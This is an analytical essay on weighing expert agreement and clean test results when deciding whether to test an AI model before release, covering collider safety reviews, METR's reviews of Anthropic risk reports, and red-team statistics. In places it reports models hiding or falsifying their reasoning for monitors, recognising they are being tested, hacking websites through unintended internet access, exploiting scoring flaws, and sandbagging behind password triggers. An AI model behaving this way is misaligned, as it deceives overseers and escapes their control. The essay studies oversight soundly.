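Suppose experts argue that the chance of catastrophe is one in a million. Suppose also that there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that their argument is flawed, and a 1% chance of catastrophe if it is. The possibility of a flaw adds 1% of one in a thousand, or ten in a million. The total risk is then about eleven in a million, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the experts have made a mistake.

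Raising the estimated risk from one in a million to eleven in a million could change the committee's decision. With a possible loss of a million units, the lower estimate doesn't justify the test. At the higher estimate, the test is worth about 5.6 units, well above the 1 unit needed to run it, although releasing the model is still better than holding it back. But the test has to work if the experts are wrong. If they judged the model safe because it behaved well on short jobs, another short job would do little to reveal their mistake, while the reviewer's longer jobs might reveal it.

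A one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny that top journals do, and a paper can be badly wrong without being retracted. They sort the possible errors into theory, model and calculation. Lord Kelvin made an error of theory when he estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old without accounting for radioactive heating, which nobody knew about yet. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test had an adequate theory but left a reaction involving lithium-7 out of their model, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. Calculation errors are even more common. Studies of hospital drug charts suggest that 1–2% of doses are wrong, even though the people writing them know that lives are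 at stake.

An error in a middling estimate could just as easily mean that the true risk is lower as that it is higher, but an estimate of one in a million can fall very little and rise a great deal. The 1% chance of catastrophe given a flawed argument is more open to doubt. If it were 0.01% instead, the total would be only 1.1 in a million and the committee would be right to refuse the test. Ord and colleagues concede that this term is the hardest to estimate. So the formula doesn't show that every low estimate is too low, but people who rely on one need to say what would probably happen if their reasoning failed.

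### The collider reviews

Ord and his co-authors applied their argument to the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which smashes protons together at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Before it started in September 2008, some people feared it might make tiny black holes that would swallow the Earth. Others worried about "strangelets", hypothetical lumps of matter that might convert ordinary matter into more of themselves.

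People had already worried about strangelets at an older American machine, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider. One analysis put the risk below two in a billion per year of operation, but Ord and colleagues counted about 30 steps in its reasoning. Even a one-in-10,000 chance of error at each step would make the chance of a flaw somewhere about 0.3%, far higher than the estimated risk. The analysis did contain a flaw. It relied on the survival of planets and stars as evidence of safety, but in 2005, when the machine had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived, however rare such planets were. Their corrected estimate was below one in a trillion per year, which still supported the original conclusion that the risk was low.

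The LHC's safety case changed too. In *Law and the end of the world*, Cartlidge (2010) recounts that a 2003 review accepted that the collider might make black holes but concluded that they would evaporate harmlessly. Some physicists then speculated that black holes might not evaporate, and in 2007 CERN set up another panel.

That panel's report, *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* by Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), relies mainly on evidence from cosmic rays, particles from space that strike the Earth with energies as high as the LHC's or higher. The panel estimates that cosmic rays have produced the equivalent of about 100,000 complete LHC programmes on the Earth, and about 10³¹ across the universe, with no sign of disaster. This argument had a gap, because a black hole made by a cosmic ray would be moving fast and might pass straight through the Earth, while one made in the collider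 could be slow enough to stay inside it. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano closed the gap by studying white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even fast-moving black holes. If such black holes existed and were dangerous, those stars would not have lasted as long as they have.

Ord and colleagues praised this layering of arguments, since a later one can still hold if an earlier one fails. But they thought the report should not be the final word. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the collider, and the chance of a flaw in the report's arguments was one in 10,000, then the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They saw no substantive argument for a figure that low.

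The physicists point to cosmic rays in reply. According to the blog post *Talking About LHC Safety* (2008), the LHC will do nothing "that the Universe hasn't previously done many times over". John Ellis, a member of the 2008 panel, told Cartlidge that every new speculation "always comes back to the cosmic-ray argument" and that the reviews were "a foregone conclusion", but he accepted that people had a right to expect CERN to show that the machine was safe.

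The physicists are probably right that the risk is low. Their cosmic-ray evidence comes from observation and would hold despite many errors in the theory of black holes, so it bears directly on what would happen if the rest of their reasoning failed. The figure of less than 10⁻⁴⁰ that Mangano once gave in a talk is harder to defend. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) objects that the chance of such a number being wrong is far greater than the number itself.

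Ellis's remark also raises doubt about how much evidence the safety reviews provided. If a panel would have reported that the collider was safe whether or not it was, its report has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is no evidence of safety. Ellis may have meant only that the physics was already clear. But four of the five panel members worked at CERN, and *The Black Hole Case* (2009), by the lawyer Eric Johnson, objects that CERN had presented its 2003 panel as independent but never said the same of this one. CERN answered that the report had passed peer review and that a committee of outside scientists had endorsed it. The physicist Adrian Kent wanted independent experts to assess such machines before anyone builds them, which would have answered the objection better.

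The panel also proposed a check on its own reasoning. Its case against strangelets assumed that the collisions behave like a very hot furnace, and Ellis and colleagues noted that the first thousand collisions of heavy nuclei would be enough for an initial test of that assumption. The test was well chosen and needed little data, but it could start only once the machine was running.

Cosmic rays had already produced the equivalent of a particle collider's experiments 10³¹ times in nature. Overseers of AI have no such record for a new model, so they have much less other evidence to rely on if the experts' argument for low risk is flawed.

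### Pascal's mugging

If the threshold for action is *C*/*L*, anyone can lower it by imagining a larger loss. In a 2007 blog post, *Pascal's Mugging*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined a stranger who threatens to kill an astronomical number of people unless the listener hands over five dollars. Even a tiny chance that the threat is real seems to make paying the better bet. Yudkowsky felt that this could not be right but couldn't satisfactorily explain why. In Nick Bostrom's dialogue *Pascal's mugging* (2009), the mugger wins over the philosopher Blaise Pascal by exploiting his commitment to maximising expected utility. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, the mugger argues from plausible facts about humanity's long future, so Pascal can't dismiss the argument as a fairy tale.

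Price replies that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. That may be true of AI in general, but it doesn't help when the experts on a particular model say its risk is tiny. Ord and colleagues discuss the same objection using the example of dropping a pencil, which nobody can prove won't destroy the world. They answer that without any plausible mechanism, not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to be disastrous, so the two possibilities cancel out. This answer is more useful to an overseer because it requires the person raising the alarm to describe how the harm would happen.

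The objection is much stronger against a ban than against a test. Suppose someone tells the committee there is a one-in-a-trillion chance of losing 10¹⁵ units. The expected loss from release is then 1,000 units, so the committee should hold the model back, which loses only 20 units. A clean result from its usual test would lower the expected loss only to about 421 units. The committee would still hold the model back, so that one test would be worth nothing. Exaggerating the loss therefore doesn't help someone who wants a single test. Someone asking for a test also has to name a result that would be more probable if the danger were real, and Pascal's mugger never does this.

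The objection still has some force. One test costs far less than holding the model back, but people can imagine endless disasters, and 20 tests at 1 unit each would cost just as much. An overseer who agrees to one test for a danger with no known mechanism will find it hard to refuse the next.

### The cost of delay

Delay can also lead to deaths. Suppose a medical model would save ten lives a week. Withholding it for a year would lead to 520 deaths, and withholding it for a three-week test would lead to 30. If the probability of danger is 1%, a year's ban is justified only if the disaster it prevents would kill more than 52,000 people. Suppose instead that developers run the test, with the same accuracy as before, and that any alarm leads to a year's ban. The test is then justified if the disaster would kill more than about 9,800 people.

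This objection counts against both the test and the ban, but about five times as strongly against the ban. If the worst plausible accident would kill 1,000 people, the committee should refuse the test as well. It could reduce the harm from the delay by letting some hospitals use the model during the three weeks.

Irreversibility can be a reason against further testing as well as for it. The OECD points out in its account of quasi-option value that the costs of a policy can be as irreversible as the harm it is meant to prevent. For example, a patient may die while testing delays the system that could have saved them.

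### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle holds, roughly, that people should guard against a serious harm before they have proof of it. Its wording varies. The 1992 Rio Declaration says only that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. The United Nations' 1982 World Charter for Nature goes further and says activities should not proceed when people do not fully understand their potential adverse effects. A 1998 declaration by environmentalists at the Wingspread conference puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

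In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) argues that strong versions of the precautionary principle give no guidance, because every option carries some risk, including doing nothing. The Charter's rule would forbid the committee both to release the medical model and to withhold it, since nobody fully understands what the model might do or what would happen to patients without it. Sunstein thinks people overlook this problem because they feel losses more strongly than missed benefits and consider one risk at a time.

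Sunstein's criticism is a good reason to reject the demand that a company prove its model safe before releasing it. It also counts against Price, who says that the bar for setting aside concerns about existential risk from AI is exceedingly high, without asking what would be lost by keeping those concerns in force. It is a much weaker objection to the reviewer's three weeks of testing. Sunstein accepts that a low risk may justify regulation and that it makes sense to spend money to prevent a small chance of disaster, and the reviewer's calculation already includes losses on both sides. His criticism would apply if the calculation left out the harm the test itself might do, such as a leaked attack method or a delayed check on a more dangerous model.

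A later article, *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein, 2006), recommends a narrower principle. When a harm would be irreversible and regulators don't know how large or likely it is, they should pay for an "option" to prevent it later. Testing a model before its weights become public keeps such an option open for three weeks. The committee can decline the test if its expense and the delay outweigh the value of the option.

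## What expert agreement on low risk does and does not show

The committee took its 1% estimate from the experts, and the argument for the reviewer's test has so far used that figure. But if so many qualified people think the model is safe, perhaps the committee should lower its estimate. Below about one in 300, the test would no longer be worth running. Whether the experts' agreement justifies an estimate that low depends on how often each of them is right and how likely they are to be wrong together.

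### When agreement is strong evidence

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet showed why a majority can be more reliable than any of its members. Suppose *n* people, an odd number, vote on a yes-or-no question. Each is right with probability *q*, and one person's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. Then:

P(majority right) = Σ C(*n*, *k*) *q*ᵏ(1 − *q*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every *k* greater than *n*/2

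Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* people out of *n*. If each person is right 60% of the time, a majority of nine is right about 73% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98%. Political theorists call this the jury theorem. The theorem also works in reverse, so if each person is right only 40% of the time, a majority of 101 is right about 2% of the time.

Near-unanimity is much stronger evidence than a bare majority. Suppose the committee would have put the probability of danger at 10% before asking anyone, and each expert judges 80% of models correctly, dangerous and harmless alike. An expert is then four times as likely to call a harmless model safe as a dangerous one, so each independent "safe" divides the odds of danger by four. With the losses and the test from the invented case, the results are:

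| Independent experts who say "safe" | Probability of danger | Value of one test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 7.9 |
| 2 | 0.69% | 3.1 |
| 3 | 0.17% | 0.02 |
| 10 | about 1 in 9 million | 0 |

Three such opinions would be enough for the committee to turn the reviewer down, and an overseer who ordered the test after ten would waste money. So expert agreement can settle the question, provided the experts are independent.

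### Experts who would be wrong together

Experts who all read the same test results are not independent. The correlation *r* between two experts' errors measures the overlap. It is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always make the same error. If each expert's estimate has an error variance of *v*, the average of *n* estimates has a variance of *v*(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. An average of *m* independent estimates would have a variance of *v*/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent experts that the group is worth:

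*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

In 1985, Robert Clemen and Robert Winkler, who studied how to combine forecasts, drew attention to how little extra experts add when their errors are correlated. Twenty experts whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 count as about 1.9 independent ones. Asking more of them hardly helps, because the count can never exceed 1/*r*, where *r* is the correlation, so even a thousand would count as slightly less than two. Adding one expert whose errors were unrelated to theirs would raise the count for the original 20 to about 2.9, if the committee weighted that opinion properly.

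The formula applies to averages of numerical estimates, so it is only a rough guide to votes of "safe" or "dangerous". Still, it suggests that 20 experts of this kind would give the committee about as much information as two independent opinions. In the row for two opinions, the test is worth about three times its price.

Experts' errors can be correlated, most obviously because they rely on the same data. Outside experts often see little beyond the company's own results, and if every test ended within an hour, they all lack data on longer jobs. People with the same training also tend to overlook the same possibilities. When Lord Kelvin estimated the Earth's age, no other physicist knew about radioactive heating either, so polling more physicists would not have corrected him.

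Incentives can do more damage because they can make each opinion less informative as well as making the opinions correlated. Suppose an expert who wants to keep a company's business would call 99% of harmless models safe, but also 90% of dangerous ones. That expert's "safe" would lower the committee's probability of danger only from 10% to about 9.2%. A verdict of "dangerous" from the same expert would be much more informative, since it would be ten times as likely for a dangerous model as for a harmless one. An overseer should therefore give more weight to opinions that go against the expert's financial interest.

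Agreement alone can't show how correlated the experts' errors are. Twenty experts who repeated one report would give the same answers as twenty who each did their own analysis whenever the report was right. The overseer has to ask what each expert examined, whether they formed a view before hearing the others', and how often the experts were wrong together in the past.

### How easily new evidence would move an estimate

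Two people can also give the same probability on very different amounts of evidence. John Maynard Keynes, in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), called the amount of relevant evidence behind a probability its weight. He used the example of drawing a ball from an urn of black and white balls. Someone who knows that the two colours are equally common gives white a probability of one half. Someone who knows nothing about the proportions may give the same answer, but it has much less weight.

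Suppose two teams each estimate that a model plants a weakness in 1% of long jobs. One team has examined 1,000 jobs and found 10 cases. The other is relying on a hunch about as reliable as evidence from 10 jobs. If the next job contains a planted weakness, the first team should raise its estimate to 1.1% and the second to 10%. In general, an estimate *p* with the weight of *N* observations rises to (*Np* + 1)/(*N* + 1) after one bad case.

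If these teams were polled only on the probability, they would appear to agree perfectly. But the second team would learn a great deal from a few more long jobs, while the first would learn almost nothing. Low weight means that a test could change people's minds about the risk, not that the risk is higher than they think.

Keynes admitted that he knew of no principle for deciding how much evidence is enough before acting. We can use the value of information to decide, by working out when an estimate based on little evidence is worth improving.

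### Deference and disagreement

Overseers usually have good reason to defer to experts. They can rarely check technical work themselves, and an overseer who overrules specialists after reading a summary will probably make more mistakes than the specialists do. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski goes further in *Epistemic Authority* (2012) and argues that a layperson should replace their own reasons with an authority's judgement instead of adding it to them. For a committee without technical training, that is often sensible advice about how likely the danger is, but whether to test is a separate question.

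Deference is harder to apply when the person who disagrees is also an expert. Philosophers call people epistemic peers if they are equally well informed about a question and equally good at judging it. In David Christensen's standard example, two friends with equally good records at mental arithmetic each work out their share of a restaurant bill, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. Christensen and Adam Elga defend the conciliatory view, which is that both should become less confident and move towards each other's answer. Thomas Kelly has defended a steadfast alternative, in which someone who has in fact reasoned well from the evidence may keep their conclusion, because otherwise the evidence would stop mattering and only the number of people on each side would count.

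Each view is partly right. The friends can't tell by reflecting on their own reasoning which of them made the mistake, so ignoring the disagreement would be arrogant. But a person who has found a real flaw in a safety argument shouldn't drop the objection just because nine colleagues haven't noticed the flaw. Those colleagues are no longer peers on that point, and the useful response is to show them the flaw.

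The committee often doesn't have to choose between the experts' estimate and the reviewer's. If nine experts put the risk at 1% and the reviewer puts it at 10%, the simple average is 1.9%. One test is worth running at 1% and at 1.9%, and at 10% it is worth trying for three clean results before release, so everyone should want some testing.

The choice matters more when the gap is wide. Suppose the nine say 0.01% and the reviewer still says 10%. The average of the ten probabilities is about 1%, which is high enough to justify the test. If the committee instead averages the logarithms of the odds, another common method, it gets about 0.02%, which is too low. Averaging probabilities makes sense if one side's analysis is mistaken and the committee gives the reviewer a one-in-ten chance of being right, while averaging log odds makes more sense if all ten interpreted the same evidence, each with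 a little random error. The committee therefore has to find out why the reviewer disagrees before it can combine the opinions.

### Agreement between Anthropic and METR

Anthropic publishes reports on the catastrophic risks from its own models, and METR has reviewed several of them. METR's reviews are unusually informative about expert agreement because they judge the evidence separately from the risk. Five of the reviews cover two dangers. One is that a misaligned model, meaning one that acts in ways its developer did not intend, undermines its developer or others. The other is that AI automates research and development (R&D), which could speed up AI progress beyond anyone's control.

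| Review | Subject | Company's verdict | Reviewer's verdict | Reviewer's access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Very low but not negligible | Agreed | Unredacted report, internal documents, staff interviews |
| March 2026 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible | Agreed | Unredacted report and other internal material |
| May 2026 | Automated R&D by Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low | Agreed, but found the evidence inadequate | Internal supplement and written answers |
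| October 2026 | Misalignment in models up to July 2026 | Low | Agreed as a best guess | Internal version of the report only |
| November 2026 | Automated R&D by models up to July 2026 | Low | Agreed, but saw a possible early warning | Internal version of the report and extensive other data |

METR accepted the conclusion every time, but its reasons changed. In October 2025 it largely accepted Anthropic's argument. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) had concluded that the risk was very low. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the argument relied on three general claims: Opus 4 was unreliable on complex tasks that took more than tens of minutes, it could not reliably hide its reasoning on such tasks, and it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations.

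METR agreed with the claim about complex tasks and mostly agreed with the other two. It thought Opus 4 could in theory do a good deal of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning without Anthropic's evaluations making this obvious, but judged this unlikely, partly because the model was not very capable. METR could also question key employees, and it asked whether anyone at Anthropic had blown the whistle about the report. During the review, Anthropic improved its case by revising the text, which largely explains why the number of significant objections fell from six to three.

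By March 2026 METR had more doubts about the tests. It worried that evaluation awareness (a model recognising that it is being tested) had weakened the results for Opus 4.6. Anthropic's alignment assessment had also missed some mild misbehaviour, so it might have missed more. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

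### A survey of 16 employees

The May 2026 review most clearly separates the level of risk from the quality of the evidence. Anthropic had to show that Opus 4.6 could not do the work of its researchers. The model scored so well on most of the relevant tests that the tests could no longer settle this, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. The crucial question was whether modest improvements to the tools around the model could let it replace an entry-level researcher within three months.

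The survey's lowest answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* points out that a person who chose it might have believed anything from 0% to 50%. If all 16 respondents had thought the chance was 40%, the survey would have shown complete agreement that the model fell short of the threshold. Such agreement therefore doesn't show that the risk was very low.

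Five of the 16 at first chose a higher answer. Anthropic then contacted only those five to clarify what they had meant. It reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of them never directly answered the question again, but Anthropic wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. In its original review, METR objected that this counted a missing answer as a no. An accurate summary would have been that, after the follow-up, 15 people put the chance below 50% and one gave no direct answer. METR expected Anthropic to correct this.

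Anthropic may well have been right about what the five employees had meant. METR saw only summaries of the conversations, but it had no reason to think the company had strongly pressured anyone. But the procedure could correct mistakes in only one direction, because Anthropic would never have contacted an employee who had misread the question and answered too low.

The survey's wording may also have nudged all 16 people towards low answers. Its opening line described the survey as one of the main inputs for ruling the capability in or out, and the crucial question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR considered this framing a minor problem. It was more sceptical that people can judge how AI affects their own work, because its earlier experiments with software developers had shown how hard that is.

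METR also questioned what the survey was meant to prove. Even if Opus 4.6 could not fully replace a researcher, AI might run all the experiments while people chose the direction, which could still speed up progress dramatically. METR would probably have rejected the "very low" verdict if it had only Anthropic's evidence. It accepted the verdict because of its own tests of the model and because there had been no credible report, in months of public use, of Opus 4.6 automating a risky field of research.

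METR's own tests were valuable because their errors were less likely to match Anthropic's. The record of public use was also valuable, and part of METR's confidence in both March and May came from it. The invented committee would not have that record, because it has to decide before release.

### From "very low" to "low"

In one assessment, Anthropic rated the risk "very low" but higher than before, after seeing a model willing to misbehave to finish difficult tasks. In August 2026 it raised its rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. It was also less sure what its strongest internal model, Model 2, could do, because its most concrete tests no longer showed improvement.

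Mowshowitz (2026) explains in a commentary also titled *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic thought its individual claims supported a rating of "very low" but chose "low" largely because it had become less certain. The company had little commercial reason to give its own models a worse rating, so the change deserves more attention than another reassurance would.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes eight main claims about misalignment. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning abilities to get around oversight unnoticed. Another is that severe, widespread misalignment is very unlikely to have escaped attention. These claims can fail together, just as experts who rely on the same source can all be wrong at once. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic accepts that if the models did have strong covert capabilities, many of the other claims would fail. He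 also doubts that the company would notice serious misbehaviour. In one evaluation, models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic found out only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records.

METR's two reviews of the August report came out in the autumn. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the report's internal version, and they called their review "relatively lightweight". Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and they found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think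 its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose. They were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

If experts agree that the risk is low only because a model's capabilities are limited, their agreement holds only until the next large improvement. Good safeguards might still work on a stronger model, but a model's inability to do harm is no evidence that a more capable successor will be unable to do it. Someone who knew only that METR agreed the risk was low in both October 2025 and October 2026 would not know how much less reassuring the later agreement was.

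METR had much better access for its November review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. An early warning is useful only if it comes while the risk is still low, so an overseer could accept METR's verdict on the risk and still order more tests because the models may have crossed the threshold.

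Outsiders can check little of this. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help other AI developers. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. Their agreement that the risk was low therefore had fairly little weight behind it, in Keynes's sense, even though METR had seen a great deal of evidence.

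METR's independence is also questionable. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties could not act as an auditor. These ties are a good reason not to count METR and Anthropic as two fully independent opinions, but a weaker reason to dismiss METR's reviews. An organisation that wanted only to please Anthropic would hardly have published the May criticisms, which Anthropic could have vetoed. But METR has agreed with the company's overall verdict in all five reviews, so they can't show whether it would recognise a dangerous model.

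### Doubts among employees

Insiders sounded much less reassured in a November 2026 news report, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which drew on more than two dozen sources. The sources said that many employees at the two companies no longer believe the strongest internal models can be released safely. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others think the companies should stop training new models. The sources also said that the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. If this is true, it undermines the kind of claim that much of Anthropic's August argument depended on, as applied to these newer models.

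The two dozen sources do not show how common the concern is, because worried people are more likely to talk to a reporter and Mills gives no figure for how many employees share their view. Employees at both companies have a financial interest in successful releases, which makes their doubts more credible than their reassurances would be, but some may have other reasons to want a slower pace. Neither company dismissed the concern. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe and that the company might slow down or hold back.

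The employees' doubts don't contradict METR's verdicts either. The August report was about whether models that existed in mid-July could cause a catastrophe, while the employees were talking about whether anyone could safely release stronger models.

### Whether there is a consensus

Agreement among experts counts as a consensus on low risk only if they are all answering the same question, one that specifies the model, the harm, the period and the safeguards in place. The experts would also need to see the important evidence, and some of them would need evidence that the company did not produce. They should give their answers as probabilities, privately, before discussing the question with each other. METR recommended part of this for Anthropic's survey, asking for more respondents, neutral wording and either a "<1%" option or the freedom to enter any percentage.

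By that standard, the evidence for a consensus is weak. Anthropic and METR agree that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models up to July 2026 was low, and nothing in the employees' accounts refutes this. But these are only two organisations, and METR depends on Anthropic for much of its data. They have also disagreed about whether Anthropic's evidence was good enough to support its verdicts. Insiders are divided even about whether training should continue on the stronger models that came later. An overseer told that "the experts agree" about one of those models should ask which experts agree and what they agree on.

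The hypothetical committee could take an afternoon to ask each of its nine experts separately for a probability, a range, and the evidence behind them. None of the nine can cite results from longer jobs with this model. Unless some of them have other evidence, such as similar models that did long jobs without trouble, their nine opinions on the reviewer's question may provide little more information than one.

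## What a clean test result can establish

The nine experts all rely on the company's own tests, which came back clean. How much those results should reassure the committee depends partly on the number of tries, but more on how likely each try was to expose a dangerous model.

### The rule of three

Suppose the company gave the model 520 requests, the number in a widely used public set called AdvBench, and it never responded harmfully. The model may be harmless, or it may do harm rarely and the testers were unlucky. If it does harm on a share *p* of requests, and the requests are independent, the chance of *n* clean results in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually take as the upper limit the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

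(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is very close to −3. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand described this "rule of three" in a 1983 medical journal paper called "If nothing goes wrong, is everything all right?" For 520 requests, the exact limit is 0.57%, or one in 174.

The 0.57% limit means that a model with a higher rate of harmful responses would pass all 520 requests less than 5% of the time. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the true rate is below 0.57%, which would depend on the prior probability. Even a rate just below the limit may not be very comforting, since it would produce more than 5,000 harmful responses a day if customers made a million similar requests daily. Bringing the limit down to one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 clean results.

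### What a clean result does to the odds

To revise its 1% estimate, the committee needs a likelihood ratio. If a dangerous model does harm at the rate *p*₁ and an acceptable one at the rate *p*₀, then *n* clean results multiply the odds of danger by:

((1 − *p*₁)/(1 − *p*₀))ⁿ

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, used this formula to work out what safety tests can show. Kaur works at APIsec Research Labs, a security company's laboratory, but nobody has to take the figures on trust, because recomputing them from the formula gives the same answers. The acceptable model here does harm half as often as the dangerous one:

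| Harm rate of the dangerous model | Clean results needed to cut the odds tenfold | What 520 clean results multiply the odds by |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 458 | 0.07 |
| 0.1% | 4,602 | 0.77 |
| 0.01% | 46,049 | 0.97 |

So 520 clean results are strong evidence about a harm that would show up once in a hundred requests, but almost no evidence about one that would show up once in ten thousand. This is partly because the table compares each rate with half that rate. If the alternative were a model that never does harm, about 23,000 clean results would be enough in the last row, but the largest of the eight public test sets that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 questions.

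Kaur also points out that at a harm rate of 1%, finding no harmful responses in 520 requests is stronger evidence than finding one. This is correct but easy to misread, because both results favour the acceptable model. The dangerous model would be expected to do harm about five times in 520 requests, and the acceptable one two or three times. Whether the model can do the harm at all is a separate question, which one confirmed case would settle but no number of clean results could.

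### Why more requests may add little

These calculations assume that every request is an independent trial. In practice, people who write test sets often produce many variations on a few templates, and a model that refuses one variation will probably refuse the next. The correction is the same as for experts with correlated errors, applied within each family of similar requests. If a family has *m* requests whose results have a correlation of *r*, then *n* requests count as roughly *n*/(1 + (*m* − 1)*r*). With 25 requests to a family and a correlation of only 0.1, 520 requests count as about 153, and the rule of three gives a limit of about 2% instead of 0.57%. Kaur treats this as an approximation, but positive correlation certainly raises the limit.

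The test requests may also differ from those a model receives in ordinary use. Kaur compared two public sets of harmful requests with 9,089 real questions from chatbot users, and found that the test requests resembled each other at least three times as closely as they resembled the real ones. An upper limit on the harm rate estimated from a test therefore can't simply be applied to ordinary use. The sets may still imitate attacks well, since most real users are not attackers.

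A thousand clean results on jobs of under an hour would show the committee that the rate of planted weaknesses on such jobs is probably no more than about 0.3%. They would not put a limit on the rate in ten-hour jobs unless there were reason to think the model behaves the same way in both.

### Discrimination matters more than volume

If a red-team campaign succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones, a failed campaign has a likelihood ratio of 10% divided by 90%, or one ninth. If dangerous models respond harmfully to 0.1% of the requests on a fixed list and safe models to 0.05%, it would take about 4,400 requests with no harmful response to give the same reassurance.

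Now suppose the campaign succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 85% of safe ones. A failure then has a likelihood ratio of only two thirds, and five independent failures are slightly less reassuring than one failure of the better campaign. Kaur's percentages are hypothetical, but the example shows why a red team's success rate against dangerous models is hard to interpret without its success rate against safe ones.

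A red-teaming campaign also counts as one try, however many requests it contains, because the red-teamer bases each request on the last reply. An independent repeat means starting again, preferably with a different person.

If a dangerous model plants a weakness in 1% of long jobs, and the people checking the code spot every one, the reviewer's test needs 92 jobs to reach its assumed sensitivity of 60%. If the model does so in only 0.1% of jobs, the test needs 916. Three weeks may not be long enough to run 916 long jobs, so the reviewer would do better to choose jobs that give the model more reason or opportunity to misbehave, as long as those jobs don't also produce more false alarms.

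### Testing the test

Testers can learn a test's sensitivity only by running it on a model that they know has the fault, which laboratory scientists would call a positive control. They also need models known to be harmless, or nearly so, to measure false alarms. Kaur writes that AI laboratories routinely build faulty models for comparison but almost never report how often their tests catch them.

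The danger in capability evaluations is that testers give a model poor tools and mistake the result for a lack of ability. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, describe an early case in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of software flaws called buffer overflows. With better tools, the same model exploited 71% on its first attempt and all of them when it could try several times. They conclude that evaluations can establish a lower bound on what a model can do but not an upper bound. They are right that evaluations cannot prove an upper bound, but if a test has reliably brought out an ability in comparable models, failing to find it in a new model is evidence that should lower the estimate of what that model can do.

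A red team can sometimes compare its results with those of outsiders. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company built an automated system to find ways past its safeguards against biological weapons. It compared the system with outsiders who had earned rewards for finding such flaws between April and September 2026, and in October it said it had met its goal of matching or exceeding them. A comparison like this can be used to estimate sensitivity even when nobody knows how many flaws exist. If outsiders found 20 flaws and a red team independently found 15 of those, the red team's sensitivity would be about 75%. The estimate will be too high if both tend to find the same easy flaws.

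### Blind audits of models with a hidden fault

Researchers have tested alignment audits more directly by giving a model a fault and asking people who don't know what it is to find it. Sheshadri and colleagues recount a 2025 exercise by Samuel Marks and colleagues in which three of four teams discovered a model's hidden goal of exploiting flaws in how it was scored during training. This result is encouraging about the audits' ability to detect faults, but the exercise included no harmless models, so it couldn't show how often the teams would have wrongly reported a fault in one.

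*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included harmless models alongside models trained to sandbag, which means hiding an ability by doing badly on a test. A red team of three or four people prepared five models. They trained two to do badly on certain tests unless the question contained a password, and they could give any of the five distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. An audit team of about the same size had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internals for signs of deception.

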